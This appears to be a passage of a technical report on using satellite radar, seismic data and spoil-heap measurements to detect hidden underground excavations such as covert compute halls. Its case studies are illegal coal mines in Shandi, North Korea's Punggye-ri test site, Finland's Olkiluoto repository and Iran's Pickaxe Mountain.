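The 10 mm threshold is low for L-band radar, because 10 mm of movement changes the phase by only about a twelfth of a cycle. Moisture in the air could easily make a stable house appear to have moved more than that. Comparing the house with others nearby removes much of this error. The team chose 80 mm because buildings in the area had moved by up to about that much for reasons other than coal mining.

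Five suspected sites remained. The researchers estimated from the radar series when digging had taken place at each, then consulted the local land authority's records of illegal mines:

| Digging estimated from radar | Digging in official records |
|---|---|
| December 2006 to January 2008 | none |
| February 2007 to July 2008 | none |
| February 2008 to April 2009 | December 2007 to February 2009 |
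| February 2009 to April 2010 | none |
| October 2009 to January 2011 | August 2009 to October 2010 |

The dates of the two matches are persuasive. In both cases the radar estimate begins about two months after the recorded start, which is reasonable for images taken an average of 77 days apart. The end date of the last site is weaker evidence because the image series stopped in January 2011. The radar positions were about 50 m from the recorded ones. The researchers explain that the houses that sank stood above the deepest coal workings, some way from the entrance that the authorities had recorded.

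The official file for the last site indicates how small an excavation the radar could detect. Miners removed 476 tonnes of coal from an area of 170 m² to a height of 2 m, a volume of 340 m³, which is about what a Crossrail machine excavated in 9 m of tunnel. The lowest part of the floor was only 10 m below the entrance, so there was little rock to span the cavity when the roof gave way.

The researchers report an accuracy of 40 per cent, meaning that two of the five suspected mines were in the records, and a detection rate of 66.67 per cent. The second figure implies that the authorities knew of three illegal mines and that the radar missed one. With only three known mines, this is statistically compatible with a true detection rate of about 10 to 99 per cent. The authorities may also have known only about the mines that were easiest to notice.

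The other three suspected sites could be mines that the authorities never found, since an official record exists only if someone was caught. The team checked the sites against old files and did no new digging or drilling there, so it could not distinguish undiscovered mines from houses that sank for some other reason. It also set the 80 mm threshold from movements in the same area. Searching another village with the thresholds fixed beforehand would be a fairer test.

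### A hall that is built to stay open

The collapse at Shandi was detectable even though the miners had hidden the entrance. They had no use for the empty space once they had removed the coal, so they had little reason to pay for lasting support. The builders of a compute hall would want the space itself, and a fall of rock could destroy expensive equipment, so they would choose strong rock, bolt and line the roof, and repair any cracks. Such a hall would be more like a room-and-pillar mine whose pillars hold.

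The tests used in Shandi would therefore miss a well-supported cavern. A threshold of 80 mm would exclude even the 13 mm trough in the London example, and lowering it to 10 mm would flag houses in Shandi that moved several times that amount with no mining beneath them. The software for recognising bowls is also limited, because it looks for steep, regular slopes that such a cavern would not produce.

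Coal miners also have to dig where there is coal. The authorities in Yangquan knew which seams were shallow enough to attract illegal miners, and this narrowed the search to a few villages. A compute hall needs power, cooling and sound rock, which leaves far more possible sites.

Comparing radar results with permits could still expose a company hiding a hall from its own government. A foreign analyst investigating a state would have more trouble, because the state issues the permits and can label the excavation as a mine. Subsidence, pumps and lorries carrying rock would all be normal at a licensed mine, and a search like the one at Zonguldak would discard the site once its position matched the map. The builders would have to keep the hall away from any longwall panels, since the subsidence that disguised it could also break its roof. An old mine with sound pillars would be safer. If the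 builders reused rooms that miners had excavated before 1991, the digging would predate the whole usable radar archive.

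## The Punggye-ri nuclear test site

Between 2006 and 2017, North Korea exploded six nuclear devices in tunnels at Punggye-ri, in its north-eastern mountains. The tunnels run through hard rock and had to stay open at least until the test, so they are more like a buried hall than a longwall coal mine is. Researchers used satellite radar to measure in detail how the largest explosion moved the mountain. The tunnelling before and after that explosion is much harder to find in radar images.

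### The mountain and its six tests

Five of the tests took place under Mount Mantap, which is about 2,200 m high. The first test, in 2006, was about 2 km further east. *A multi-technology analysis of the 2017 North Korean nuclear test* (Gaebler, Ceranna and colleagues, 2019) describes the mountain's core as granite or diorite, a similar crystalline rock. About 200 m of loosely consolidated volcanic deposits and a thin cap of basalt lie above the core. The volcanic layer forms steep slopes that slide easily, so landslides, as well as the explosion itself, may move the surface after a test.

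Seismometers detect nuclear tests from thousands of kilometres away but locate them only roughly. For the 2017 test, the international monitoring network combined data from 125 stations, but the area of uncertainty was still 110 km² because few of the stations were near North Korea. Seismologists can locate the six tests much more precisely relative to one another. Waves from two neighbouring explosions take almost the same route to a distant station, so errors in the assumed wave speed nearly cancel when the arrival times are subtracted. Gaebler and colleagues used this method to find the tests' relative positions to within 100 m. To place the tests on a map, they needed the true position of one of them, which they took from radar measurements of the test of 6 January 2016.

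### Ten centimetres in January 2016

Wei (2017), in *Location and source characteristics*, studied that test with L-band images from the Japanese satellite ALOS-2. The images showed possible surface movement on Mount Mantap, the first measured from a nuclear test since 1992. Wei suggests that the explosion may have either raised the ground or set off a landslide that moved about 1 km² of the western slope by up to 10 cm.

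For the first explanation, Wei used the Mogi model, which geologists also apply to magma chambers under volcanoes. It treats the explosion as a small sphere expanding in elastic rock. If a cavity of radius R at depth d forms by pushing rock outwards, flat ground at a horizontal distance x rises by about

u = R³d/(d² + x²)^(3/2)

Directly above a cavity of radius R at depth d, the ground rises by R³/d². The rise halves at a horizontal distance of 0.77d, so the width of the bump indicates the depth, and its height then gives the size of the cavity. Wei also accounted for the shape of the mountain, and located the explosion at 41.2993°N, 129.0715°E, with an uncertainty of 100 m, at a depth of 420 to 700 m, with a cavity radius of 23 to 27 m. For a radius of 25 m and a depth of 560 m, the simple formula gives a rise of 5 cm. Assuming the rock was granite, Wei estimated a yield equivalent to 11.6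 to 24.4 kilotons of TNT.

These results agree fairly well with the seismic evidence. Zhao, Xie and colleagues used seismic waves to locate the test about 330 m from Wei's location for it (*Seismological investigation of the 2016 January 6 North Korean underground nuclear test*). But the landslide explanation remains possible, because the images came from one viewing direction and so could not distinguish uplift from sideways movement.

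The choice between the two explanations affects the estimated locations of the other tests. *Absolute locations of the North Korean nuclear tests* also used radar measurements of the January 2016 test to place all six. If the greatest movement came from a landslide beside the explosion, every test on such a map would be shifted by the same distance. The shift is unlikely to be large, because Gaebler and colleagues' position for the 2017 test is 400 to 500 m from one that other researchers obtained from separate radar images.

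It is unclear whether free images would have been good enough. Wei found that Sentinel-1A images of the January test had lost coherence. Yet the German geological survey BGR produced an interferogram of the same test from Sentinel-1A images, and GIS Resources' *North Korea’s Nuclear Bomb Test Mapped by Europe’s Sentinel-1a* describes it as showing both uplift and subsidence. Gaebler and colleagues call the Sentinel results for the 2016 tests excellent, and even cite Wei in support. Wei and BGR may have chosen different image pairs or filtered them differently.

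### Why interferometry failed in September 2017

The test of 3 September 2017 was far larger. Seismologists put it at magnitude 6.3 and recorded a smaller event about eight and a half minutes later. Satellite photographs showed a possible subsidence crater and more landslides than after any earlier test, according to *North Korea's Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2017), an analysis by 38 North, a website that monitors North Korea.

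Gaebler and colleagues compared ALOS-2 images from 29 August and 12 September and measured movements of up to 10 cm towards or away from the satellite over an area of about 3 by 4 km. The corresponding area after the January 2016 test was 1.5 by 1.5 km. But around the summit, where the ground had moved most, coherence fell below 0.25 and the phase was unusable. Sentinel-1 and TerraSAR-X interferograms also failed there, as expected from their shorter wavelengths.

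As over a longwall mine, part of the difficulty was that the ground moved by metres and the movement changed steeply from place to place. A movement of 3.5 m along the line of sight would produce 29 fringes at L-band and more than 220 at X-band, all on one mountain. The explosion also disturbed the surface. Baek, Jung and Kim (2020), in *Satellite radar observation of large surface collapses*, compared photographs from before and after the test and found that vegetation had disappeared from the summit and ridge, which would have reduced coherence further.

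### Movement in three dimensions

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *The rise, collapse, and compaction of Mt. Mantap*, therefore used offset tracking, the amplitude-matching method that analysts also apply to the deep centres of mining bowls. Their TerraSAR-X images had a resolution of 0.45 m along the line of sight and 1.1 m along the satellite's track. The errors were about a tenth of the resolution, or roughly 5 and 11 cm, which is small compared with movements of several metres.

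Each pair of images gives two offsets. If the satellite flew exactly north or south, they would be

slant offset = U cos θ ± E sin θ

track offset = ±N

U, E and N are upward, eastward and northward movement, and the signs depend on whether the satellite is ascending or descending. In principle, one ascending and one descending pair are enough to find all three. Wang and colleagues used two ascending and two descending tracks, which gave eight readings for three unknowns and so provided a check. They calculated the movement on a grid with 300 m spacing.

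The top of the mountain had spread outwards by up to 3.5 m, and a central area had sunk by about 0.5 m. Although the horizontal movement was larger on the steep western and southern flanks, landslides are an unlikely cause, because they follow the slope downwards and the ground here moved almost horizontally. The landslides visible in photographs were also only 10 to 100 m across and confined to existing channels, too small to account for the movement of a whole mountainside.

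Baek and colleagues disagree, concluding that landslides contributed substantially. They found that the compass direction of the movement was within 90 degrees of the downhill direction at 84 per cent of points. This is weak evidence, because an explosion beneath a summit also pushes the ground outwards, which on a map is the downhill direction. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns are hard to separate. How steeply the ground moved is a better guide, and it supports Wang and colleagues' interpretation for most of the mountain.

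### Explosion, collapse and compaction

A simple expanding cavity cannot explain these measurements. According to the Royal Astronomical Society's *Space-based radar suggests North Korean nuke equivalent to '17 Hiroshimas'*, researchers led by K. M. Sreejith estimated that the explosion left a cavity 66 m in radius, 540 m below the summit. For those values, the Mogi formula gives a rise of about 1 m directly above the cavity and, on flat ground, a maximum horizontal movement of less than 40 cm. The mountain actually moved several metres sideways, and its centre sank.

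The shape of the mountain explains part of the difference, since there is little rock beyond a steep flank to hold it back. Wang and colleagues included the real terrain in their model. They represented the explosion and the collapse immediately after it as one sphere, 300 m in radius, containing the detonation chamber and the damaged rock around it. The sphere reproduced the horizontal movement well but not the small vertical movement. To account for the missing uplift, they added a larger body of compacted rock, shaped like a flattened ball about 1,600 m across and 940 m high.

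The radar images were taken before the explosion and about a week after it, so they show only the total ground movement between those dates, not the movement from each stage. The evidence for the sequence of stages comes mostly from seismic waves.

The waves from the main event came mostly from a source pushing outwards in all directions, as expected of an explosion. In Gaebler and colleagues' reconstruction, the strength of that source rose to a peak and then fell to 23 per cent of the peak value. They attribute the drop to a partial collapse of the cavity straight after the explosion.

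The smaller event came 8 minutes and 32 seconds later. Wang and colleagues multiplied its waves by −60 and found that they closely matched those of the explosion. The negative sign means that the rock moved inwards rather than outwards. They located this collapse about 700 m south of the explosion, towards the tunnel entrance, with an uncertainty of 200 m north-south and 700 m east-west. The collapse may have involved the tunnels or the broken rock above the explosion. Wang and colleagues left it out of their model of the surface because its effect was probably local.

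The evidence for slow compaction is less direct. The surface movement implies a source of magnitude 5.5, about two and a half times as strong as the magnitude 5.24 source implied by the seismic waves. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to movement too slow to produce seismic waves. The comparison depends on the rock stiffness they assumed, and no independent measurement establishes the size or shape of the compacted body. Their explanation is still plausible, because similar compaction followed underground tests in Nevada, where the ground initially sank at 1 to 7 cm a year.

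### How depth affects the estimated yield

At greater depth, the weight of the rock above limits the cavity's growth more, so a deeper explosion produces weaker seismic waves than a shallow one of the same yield. If seismologists assume too shallow a depth, they underestimate the yield. Seismic waves alone give only a rough estimate of the depth, so Wang and colleagues estimated it from the radar measurements.

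Their model put the centre of the source 450 m below the summit, with an uncertainty of 100 m, and their best estimate of the yield was 191 kilotons. Depths between 350 and 550 m gave yields between 171 and 209 kilotons. They also give a much wider range of 120 to 304 kilotons for a depth of 450 m, mainly because the strength of the seismic source is uncertain. Better radar measurements could narrow the depth range, but most of the uncertainty in the yield would remain.

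The bomb was probably deeper than the centre of the modelled source, because an explosion damages the rock above it more than the rock below. Water flowed from the tunnel entrance after the test, so the tunnel may have risen gently from the entrance to let water drain out. If it did, the bomb was 600 to 700 m below the surface. If the yield estimate kept rising with depth at the same rate, it would be nearly 220 kilotons at 600 m.

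Other estimates overlap only partly. Gaebler and colleagues used seismic waves to estimate that the explosion was 400 to 800 m deep and had a yield of 160 to 400 kilotons. The upper yield comes from a standard conversion of magnitude 6.2. But computer simulations suggested that the mountain's shape focused the waves downwards, which strengthened the distant signals. The standard corrections for distance, designed for earthquakes, can also exaggerate the size of a shallow explosion. Together these effects could have raised the magnitude by 0.3, and removing them reduces the estimate to 160 kilotons.

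Sreejith's team estimated a yield of 245 to 271 kilotons from ALOS-2 interferograms. That range is much narrower than the spread between studies, so it probably leaves out some of the uncertainty in the model. He, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Inversion and 3D Deformation Monitoring Method of Underground Nuclear Explosion*, used the same satellite and estimated a depth of about 550 m, although they note that uneven rock could mean the explosion was deeper. They place the explosion about 300 m from Wang and colleagues' position, well beyond the 50 m uncertainty that Wang and colleagues give. The 50 m figure assumes uniform elastic rock, but several explosions have shattered the mountain.

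He and colleagues also combined phase with offsets to map the movement in three dimensions. They found up to 3.3 m of horizontal movement and about 1 m of vertical movement, with some places rising and others sinking. At 40 points along two lines across the mountain, their results typically differed from Wang and colleagues' by 0.7 m east to west and 0.35 m north to south. There were no ground instruments to check which was more accurate.

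### Traces of collapsed tunnels

Baek and colleagues argue that Wang and colleagues used too large a window to match the images, which smoothed their map so much that local collapses disappeared. A smaller window shows more detail but also more noise, so Baek and colleagues matched ALOS-2 images using 36 window sizes and took the median result at each place. On ground that should not have moved, the errors were 3 to 4 cm.

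Baek and colleagues' map shows up to 5.15 m of horizontal movement. The vertical movement is very uneven, with more than 1.5 m of uplift close to more than 1 m of subsidence. Some of the subsidence follows lines across the mountain. Baek and colleagues compared these lines with a tunnel map that North Korean officials had shown to journalists and suggested that tunnels had collapsed.

This explanation probably does not account for most of the sinking. The surface lost an estimated 428,000 m³ in the area containing the lines. To produce that volume, a tunnel 5 m wide and 4 m high would have to collapse completely along more than 21 km, but the explosion was only about 2.5 km from the entrance. A cavity 66 m in radius contains 1.2 million m³, so its collapse and the compaction of the surrounding rock could easily supply the volume, even if weakened rock along the tunnels influenced the shape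 of the subsidence.

The subsidence also matches the tunnels only loosely. Baek and colleagues had no coordinates for the tunnels and positioned the tunnel map by hand from a photograph. The strongest subsidence, averaging 69 cm over 0.38 km², was west of the explosion, where the map showed no tunnels. They suggest that an unknown underground facility collapsed there. Broken rock or a landslide seems a simpler explanation, but the radar cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

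Timing may also have affected the vertical results. One image pair ended on 12 September and the other on 28 September. If the mountain kept sinking between those dates, the two pairs measured different amounts of movement, and combining them would distort the result.

### Movement in the years after the test

The ground can keep compacting long after an underground explosion. *INSAR observations of the DPRK event series* (2017), a conference abstract from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reports, from archived images taken by the European ERS satellites, that the ground at Pahute Mesa and Rainier Mesa, two parts of the Nevada test site, sank for several years after explosions there. The researchers also used time-series analysis to look for movement at Punggye-ri in the weeks and months after the tests, but the abstract gives no rate. The rate of any long-term subsidence at Mount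 Mantap remains uncertain, and the Nevada figures may not apply there because the rock and water conditions differ.

Earthquakes show that the rock there has not settled completely. *Seismic detection of strong ground motions by MW5.6 North Korean nuclear explosion* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports ten shallow events of at least magnitude 2.5 within 15 km during the five months after the 2017 test. A study published in *Science* in September 2026, as reported in Yeni Şafak's *North Korea nuclear tests reactivated dormant faults*, identified 1,399 local earthquakes between 2008 and 2025. They became more frequent about three weeks after the 2017 test and continued through 2025, increasingly along two faults. Small movements near the mountain could therefore come from faults or compacting rock, even if nobody is digging.

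### Helping inspectors find a test

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, would give inspectors 60 days to search for evidence of a suspected explosion, in an area that could cover about 1,000 km². Even with a seismic location uncertain by only 10 km, they would have more than 300 km² of mountains to search. Suárez and Berrocal (2019), in *The Potential use of Interferometric Techniques in the Location and Size Estimation*, propose using free Sentinel-1 interferograms at the start of an inspection to decide where to make detailed measurements.

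They tried the method on the 2017 test and reported that a crescent-shaped area on Mount Mantap had sunk by about 0.4 m. However, they date the images 28 August and 19 September, which are 22 days apart, but call the interval 12 days. Sentinel-1 passes over the same track at multiples of six days, so one date must be wrong, and 9 September would fit the 12-day interval. They also identify the collapsed flank as the eastern one in some passages and the western one in others.

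The reported depth of the subsidence is doubtful too. Dense vegetation made the Sentinel-1B interferogram of He and colleagues too noisy to use, and Gaebler and colleagues rejected Sentinel data for the centre of the mountain. A movement of 0.4 m along the line of sight is about 14 C-band fringes, and software cannot count them reliably across ground that has lost coherence.

A patch where coherence had suddenly disappeared could guide inspectors even if they did not know the depth, provided the surrounding ground remained coherent. After the 2017 test, Wang and colleagues outlined such a patch in ALOS-2 images. It covered about 9 km², less than 1 per cent of the permitted search area. NISAR now provides free L-band images, which suit vegetated ground, so inspectors would have much better open data after a future test than Suárez and Berrocal did.

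### Detecting the tunnelling

*North Korea's Underground Facilities* (Lewis, 2005) quotes South Korea's intelligence chief as saying that his country and the United States had monitored signs of digging at a tunnel near Kilju, the district around the test site, since the late 1990s. He said the tunnel's purpose was unclear and there was no evidence yet of a nuclear test. North Korea carried out its first test at Punggye-ri in 2006.

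38 North's *The Challenge of Predicting Future North Korean Nuclear Tests* (2016) reports fewer visible preparations before the January 2016 test than before the 2013 test. Crews were also digging at the West Portal, a separate tunnel entrance, which made it hard to distinguish construction from test preparation.

In *New Evidence that North Korea Could Still Conduct Nuclear Tests at Punggye-ri* (April 2018), 38 North inferred from a rapidly growing spoil heap in satellite photographs that crews had dug substantially further at the West Portal after the sixth test. A then-recent image showed about a dozen mining carts on the heap, and tunnelling appeared to have continued until at least early March. Spoil shows that someone has been digging even if the surface above the tunnel has not moved.

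The article also contains an ALOS-2 interferogram from the European Union Satellite Centre. It shows strong disturbance at Mount Mantap, but not in the areas accessible through the South and West Portals, about 2.5 and 3.5 km from the summit. 38 North used this to challenge claims that the explosion had wrecked the entire site. An empirical rule supports the argument. Under this rule, rock damage extends up to 150 m times the cube root of the yield in kilotons, or about 950 m for 250 kilotons. Mount Mantap could therefore be unusable for further tests while the other two areas remained sound.

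Tunnelling may have moved the surface around the West Portal even though the interferogram shows no disturbance there. The interferogram used images from 29 August, 12 September and 26 September 2017, so it covers at most the first three weeks of digging after the test. More than five months of tunnelling followed. The map was also coloured to show the effects of a nuclear explosion, so movements of a few millimetres could easily have gone unnoticed.

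No published study appears to have measured surface movement caused by tunnelling alone at Punggye-ri. Some may have occurred, because the radar studies concentrated on the explosions. If drainage is ignored, the trough formula gives a settlement of only 0.4 mm for a tunnel with a cross-section of 20 m² at a depth of 400 m, with a volume loss of 1 per cent and a K of 0.5. Vegetation, snow and steep slopes would make even a much larger movement hard to measure there with C-band images.

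Drainage could have moved the ground more, as it did above the Swiss tunnels. Water flowed out of the tunnel after the 2017 test, but nobody outside North Korea knows how much had drained during construction or how far the water pressure fell. A long series of L-band images from before 2017 might show a broad subsidence bowl, if an analyst could separate it from the effects of the earlier explosions.

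North Korea demolished the tunnel entrances in front of foreign journalists in May 2018. 38 North's *North Korea’s Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2021) found no sign in satellite images that crews were reopening them, only security patrols, road repairs and probable radiation monitoring. 38 North thought the site could probably be used again if the tunnels inside were intact, and expected new digging at the entrances to be visible from space. In June 2022 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported signs that North Korea had reopened one of the tunnels, possibly to prepare for another test. As of September 2026, North Korea had not carried out another nuclear test since the 2017 explosion.

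## Excavation in hard rock: Olkiluoto and Pickaxe Mountain

The explosions at Punggye-ri moved Mount Mantap by metres, which makes any effect of the tunnelling hard to find. At Olkiluoto, on the west coast of Finland, and at Pickaxe Mountain, in central Iran, crews have dug large spaces out of hard rock and kept them open, as the builders of a compute hall would. Geodesists had instruments on the ground at Olkiluoto ten years before the digging began, but foreign analysts have none on Pickaxe Mountain and depend largely on satellites.

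### A repository in Finnish bedrock

The Finnish company Posiva is building a permanent repository for spent nuclear fuel at Olkiluoto. Crews began the access tunnel in late summer 2004, according to Lehto and Vuorio's *Current Status of the Nuclear Waste Management Programme in Finland*. The tunnel led to ONKALO, an underground research facility designed so that it could later become part of the repository. *Data centers bring investments and work to Finland*, a page by YIT, one of the contractors, describes a spiral access tunnel, four vertical shafts and more than 10 km of tunnels. Crews will add about 40 km of disposal tunnels, opening new ones as they close old ones, until about the 2120s.

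The UK government's *Excavation starts on final tunnels at world’s first spent fuel disposal facility* gives the depth as 400 to 430 m. Drilling and test reports from the site, such as those listed with *Core drilling of hydco drillholes ONK-PP262 and ONK-PP274 in ONKALO at Olkiluoto*, describe veined gneiss and very coarse-grained (pegmatitic) granite, both hard crystalline rocks. If the tunnels have an average cross-section of 35 m², which is plausible where lorries have to pass, the first 10 km have a volume of 350,000 m³, about a thousand times that of the illegal coal mine at Shandi.

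### Movement at the surface

The National Land Survey of Finland's *Detecting crustal deformation* describes a network of ten satellite-positioning pillars that geodesists set up at Olkiluoto in 1994 and later extended. They measure the pillars twice a year and have also used precise levelling since 2003 to track small changes in height.

In *GPS monitoring of bedrock stability at Olkiluoto nuclear waste disposal site* (2013), Nyberg, Kallio and Koivula analysed GPS measurements from 1996 to 2012, a period that included about eight years of digging. Most of the horizontal movements were slower than 0.1 mm a year, and the measurements agreed to within about 1 mm. The researchers detected some movement near the site's permanent station. Their method of correcting for the lower atmosphere changed the results at some pillars, so these small rates depend partly on the processing.

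The trough formula predicts this stability. For a single tunnel with a cross-section of 35 m² at a depth of 420 m, a volume loss of 1 per cent and a K of 0.5, it gives a settlement of 0.7 mm. The horizontal movement would be even smaller, and measurements at the pillars could easily have missed it.

Drainage could have moved the ground much more. *Assessment of disturbances caused by construction and operation* (2003), written the year before digging began, forecast that up to 600,000 m³ of groundwater a year (19 litres a second) could flow into ONKALO if nobody sealed the rock. The water table could have fallen by several hundred metres.

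If the water table had fallen by 200 m, the water pressure in the top 400 m of rock would have dropped by about 1.5 MPa on average. By the formula that Zangerl and colleagues used at the Gotthard, the surface would have sunk by 0.25 × 1.5 × 400/25,000 m, or 6 mm, if the rock were as stiff as unbroken granite. It would have sunk by 3 cm if the rock were as soft as the fractured rock at the Gotthard appeared to be.

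A bowl 3 cm deep could pull a pillar on its flank several millimetres inwards. If a pillar had moved 5 mm during the eight years of digging, its average rate over the whole series would be about 0.3 mm a year. Most pillars moved at less than a third of that rate, so severe drainage before 2012 is unlikely, at least near the pillars. A repository has to keep groundwater away from the fuel, so Posiva had a strong reason to seal the rock. The builders of a compute hall might also seal the rock to protect their equipment, which would reduce ground movement too.

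The horizontal rates do not rule out a few millimetres of sinking, which levelling is better suited to detect. InSAR could in principle measure this sinking too, but no published study appears to have done so above the repository. The National Land Survey of Finland's *Analysis and processing of SAR images* notes that vegetation complicates InSAR in the country's forests. The buildings at Olkiluoto should provide some persistent scatterers, but Sentinel-1 did not begin taking images until ten years after the digging started. Even a good series of images would probably not show a total settlement of less than 1 mm.

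### Why inspectors have to rule out secret digging

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards, which are checks that states have not diverted nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors normally count the fuel and can measure it again if a camera or seal fails. At Olkiluoto, they cannot remeasure the fuel once Posiva has sealed it in canisters and buried it.

Heikkinen (2021), in *Geophysical methods to detect tunnelling at a geological repository site*, explains that inspectors then have to verify the records indirectly, by ruling out undeclared activities. If a state dug a hidden tunnel to the canisters, it could remove fuel while the records still listed every canister in its place.

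Posiva's own work makes this harder. According to a 2018 article by the Finnish nuclear regulator STUK in the ESARDA Bulletin, a European safeguards journal, Posiva cannot fix the repository's layout in advance because crews may meet unexpected rock. Construction will also continue while other parts receive fuel. Blasting and lorries carrying rock will be normal at Olkiluoto for about a century, so inspectors have to find digging that differs from the declared plans, much as investigators in Zonguldak compared subsidence with maps of legal mines. STUK has staff on site practically full time, but the international inspectorates do not and have to rely more on technology.

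Drilling to check whether the rock is intact is not an option, because a borehole could damage the barrier that isolates the fuel. *Geophysical Methods To Exclude Undeclared Activities At A Geological Repository* (Okko and Heikkinen, 2021) reviews the alternatives. Magnetic, gravity and electrical surveys made from another tunnel or a borehole detect a tunnel at no more than 10 to 60 m. Ground-penetrating radar reaches some tens of metres in good conditions. Seismic reflection, which records echoes of sound waves, can reach several hundred metres, but it needs many sensors and skilled staff. Natural features in the rock can also look like tunnels.

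Fewer methods are available from the surface. Okko and Heikkinen cite a 2010 analysis by Isaksson and colleagues of whether anyone could find an abandoned repository at depths down to 500 m without knowing it existed. Only seismic reflection might have had enough range and resolution, but it would not have shown the layout in detail.

Sensors installed in the rock beforehand are more useful. Okko and Pentti (2018), in *Monitoring at the Olkiluoto Repository Site Supports for Safeguards Findings*, report that STUK already used Posiva's microseismic network, which locates blasts. They recommend that inspectors also use water pressure measurements from deep boreholes. When a new tunnel cuts a zone of water-bearing fractures, water leaks out and the pressure falls even at distant points in that zone.

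In *Safeguards Usability of Monitoring for Safety at the Olkiluoto Repository Site*, Okko, Honkamaa and colleagues show that the pressure changed in several monitored boreholes when a single probe hole leaked. Such a small leak would hardly have moved the surface, so pressure sensors are far more sensitive than InSAR to some kinds of digging in hard rock. However, somebody has to install them in the right place, with the owner's permission, before digging starts.

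Satellites can observe a site without permission. In *Safeguarding Geological Repositories Using Geophysical Monitoring and Satellite Imagery*, Niemeyer and Okko (2018) expect them to record the site's original state, help check its declared design and detect undeclared activity, but note that satellites monitor only the surface. After a repository closes, satellite images and geophysical sensors would be almost the only unattended technical means of detecting an attempt to reach the fuel.

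Okko and Heikkinen suggest that remote sensing might be the primary means of detecting undeclared activity. A tunnel is hard to detect, but digging one takes months, as well as energy, transport and equipment. Anyone tunnelling to a repository from a distance would therefore give several months' warning. *Effective Access Monitoring at Geological Repositories* (Finch, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019) includes the heap of excavated rock and its conveyor among the surface features of a model repository.

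Satellites can record such things without measuring any movement of the ground.

### Six years of radar brightness at Pickaxe Mountain

In 2020, after suspected sabotage destroyed a workshop at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment complex, the head of the country's nuclear programme announced a replacement inside a nearby mountain. The workshop had assembled centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The new site lies under Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La, or Pickaxe Mountain, 2 km south of the complex. Iran has reportedly never answered the IAEA's requests for information and access.

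*New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026), by the Washington research institute CSIS, follows the site from 2020 in Sentinel-1 radar and Sentinel-2 optical images. The radar part used amplitude change detection, which compares how brightly the ground reflected the radar on different dates. It did not use the phase, so it did not measure sinking or uplift.

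Amplitude change detection suits a desert because undisturbed, flat ground returns little of the pulse and looks dark. A wall, a vehicle or a heap of broken rock returns more. Analysts usually express the change in decibels:

change = 10 · log₁₀(I₂/I₁)

I₁ and I₂ are the echo intensities on the two dates. A road that becomes 60 per cent brighter has changed by 2 dB.

The brightness of a single pixel can be misleading because the echoes within it add up or cancel at random. This graininess, called speckle, has a standard deviation of about 1/√n of the average intensity when an analyst averages n independent samples, which is 100 per cent for one sample and 10 per cent for 100 samples taken along a road. Undisturbed desert tends to produce nearly the same speckle on each pass from the same orbit, so much of it cancels when an analyst compares the images.

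CSIS examined five points of interest and the roads between them, and divided the history of the site into three phases:

| Period | Changes in the images | Interpretation by CSIS |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to April 2024 | large changes, with much newly bare soil | heavy construction and road building |
| April 2024 to January 2026 | fewer changes, except in late 2025 | consolidation |
| from January 2026 | stronger radar echoes on every road and near the portals, with less bare soil | heavier use and probable construction inside, rather than new excavation |

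When crews cut a new road, the radar signal changes and the optical images show more bare soil. In 2026 the radar signal rose while the area of bare soil fell. Together, these changes suggest traffic, equipment and hardened surfaces on ground that crews had cleared earlier.

Sharper optical images taken on 9 July and 9 August 2026 show new concrete on the roads and around the portals, heavier protection at the south and east portals than in September 2025, and less spoil. Radar brightness alone would not establish that Iran had paved the roads. CSIS describes graded roads as bright, but smooth concrete or asphalt often looks dark to radar because it reflects the pulse away from the satellite.

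Wet soil is an unlikely cause of the surge, although it also brightens a radar image. CSIS found no change at the Natanz complex itself, which has nearly the same weather. A change of satellite is also unlikely to be the cause, because no Sentinel-1 satellite was lost or replaced in January 2026.

Analysts disagreed about the pace of work in 2025. In October, Rodgers concluded in *CSIS Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity* that Iran had stepped up construction after the American and Israeli strikes in June. In *Update on Iran’s Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025) examined images from the same months and saw late-stage construction, without expansion or acceleration. The later CSIS series fits their view somewhat better because those months fall in its quieter phase, although it also shows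 some changes in late 2025. Two or three sharp photographs show what crews have built, but a radar series taken every week or two is a better guide to how fast they are working.

In a memorandum of 17 June 2026, Iran promised to maintain the status quo of its nuclear programme. CSIS found from the images that construction continued at a high rate while the memorandum applied.

The images do not show the site's purpose. CSIS lists centrifuge assembly, uranium enrichment and other weapons-related work as possibilities. It could neither confirm nor refute an Israeli claim that Iran had moved centrifuges inside in autumn 2025. Construction was continuing, there was no extra security and the only vehicles were construction traffic, which suggested that the site was not yet ready for enrichment. Similar images of a compute hall could show when its builders had finished digging and begun fitting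 it out, but not whether it held servers or centrifuges.

### From a spoil heap to an excavated volume

The size of a spoil heap, such as the one at Punggye-ri's West Portal, gives a rough estimate of how much rock crews have removed. Analysts can make a terrain model from pairs of optical images taken at different angles and subtract a model from before the digging began. The height difference, summed over the heap's area, is its volume, P.

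Broken rock takes up more room than solid rock because of the gaps between the pieces. The excavated volume is therefore

V = P/B

where B is the bulking factor. Freshly blasted hard rock typically has a B of 1.5 to 1.7. Bulldozers and the weight of the heap then pack the pieces more closely, so 1.3 to 1.7 is a reasonable range for a heap of unknown history.

Suppose a heap covers 6,000 m² and is 10 m thick on average. P is then 60,000 m³. With B = 1.5, V is 40,000 m³, and across the range for B it is between about 35,000 and 46,000 m³. An error of 1 m in the average thickness changes V by another 10 per cent.

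A volume of 40,000 m³ would be enough for a hall 200 m long, 20 m wide and 10 m high, but the crews also had to dig a way in. An access tunnel 500 m long with a cross-section of 40 m² would account for 20,000 m³, leaving enough for a hall only 100 m long. A tunnel 1 km long would account for the whole volume, leaving none for a hall. The volume of the heap is an approximate upper limit on the excavated space, provided all the spoil is there.

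Albright and colleagues saw the spoil heap near Pickaxe Mountain's eastern entrances shift in 2025, probably in part because Iran was using rock to cover an extension of one portal. By July 2026, according to CSIS, crews had flattened and removed spoil across the site. Measuring the heaps only then would underestimate the excavation. Archived images from when the heaps were largest give a better estimate, but they still miss rock that lorries took away at once or that crews crushed for concrete. Soil and rock from surface cuts around the portals inflate the estimate.

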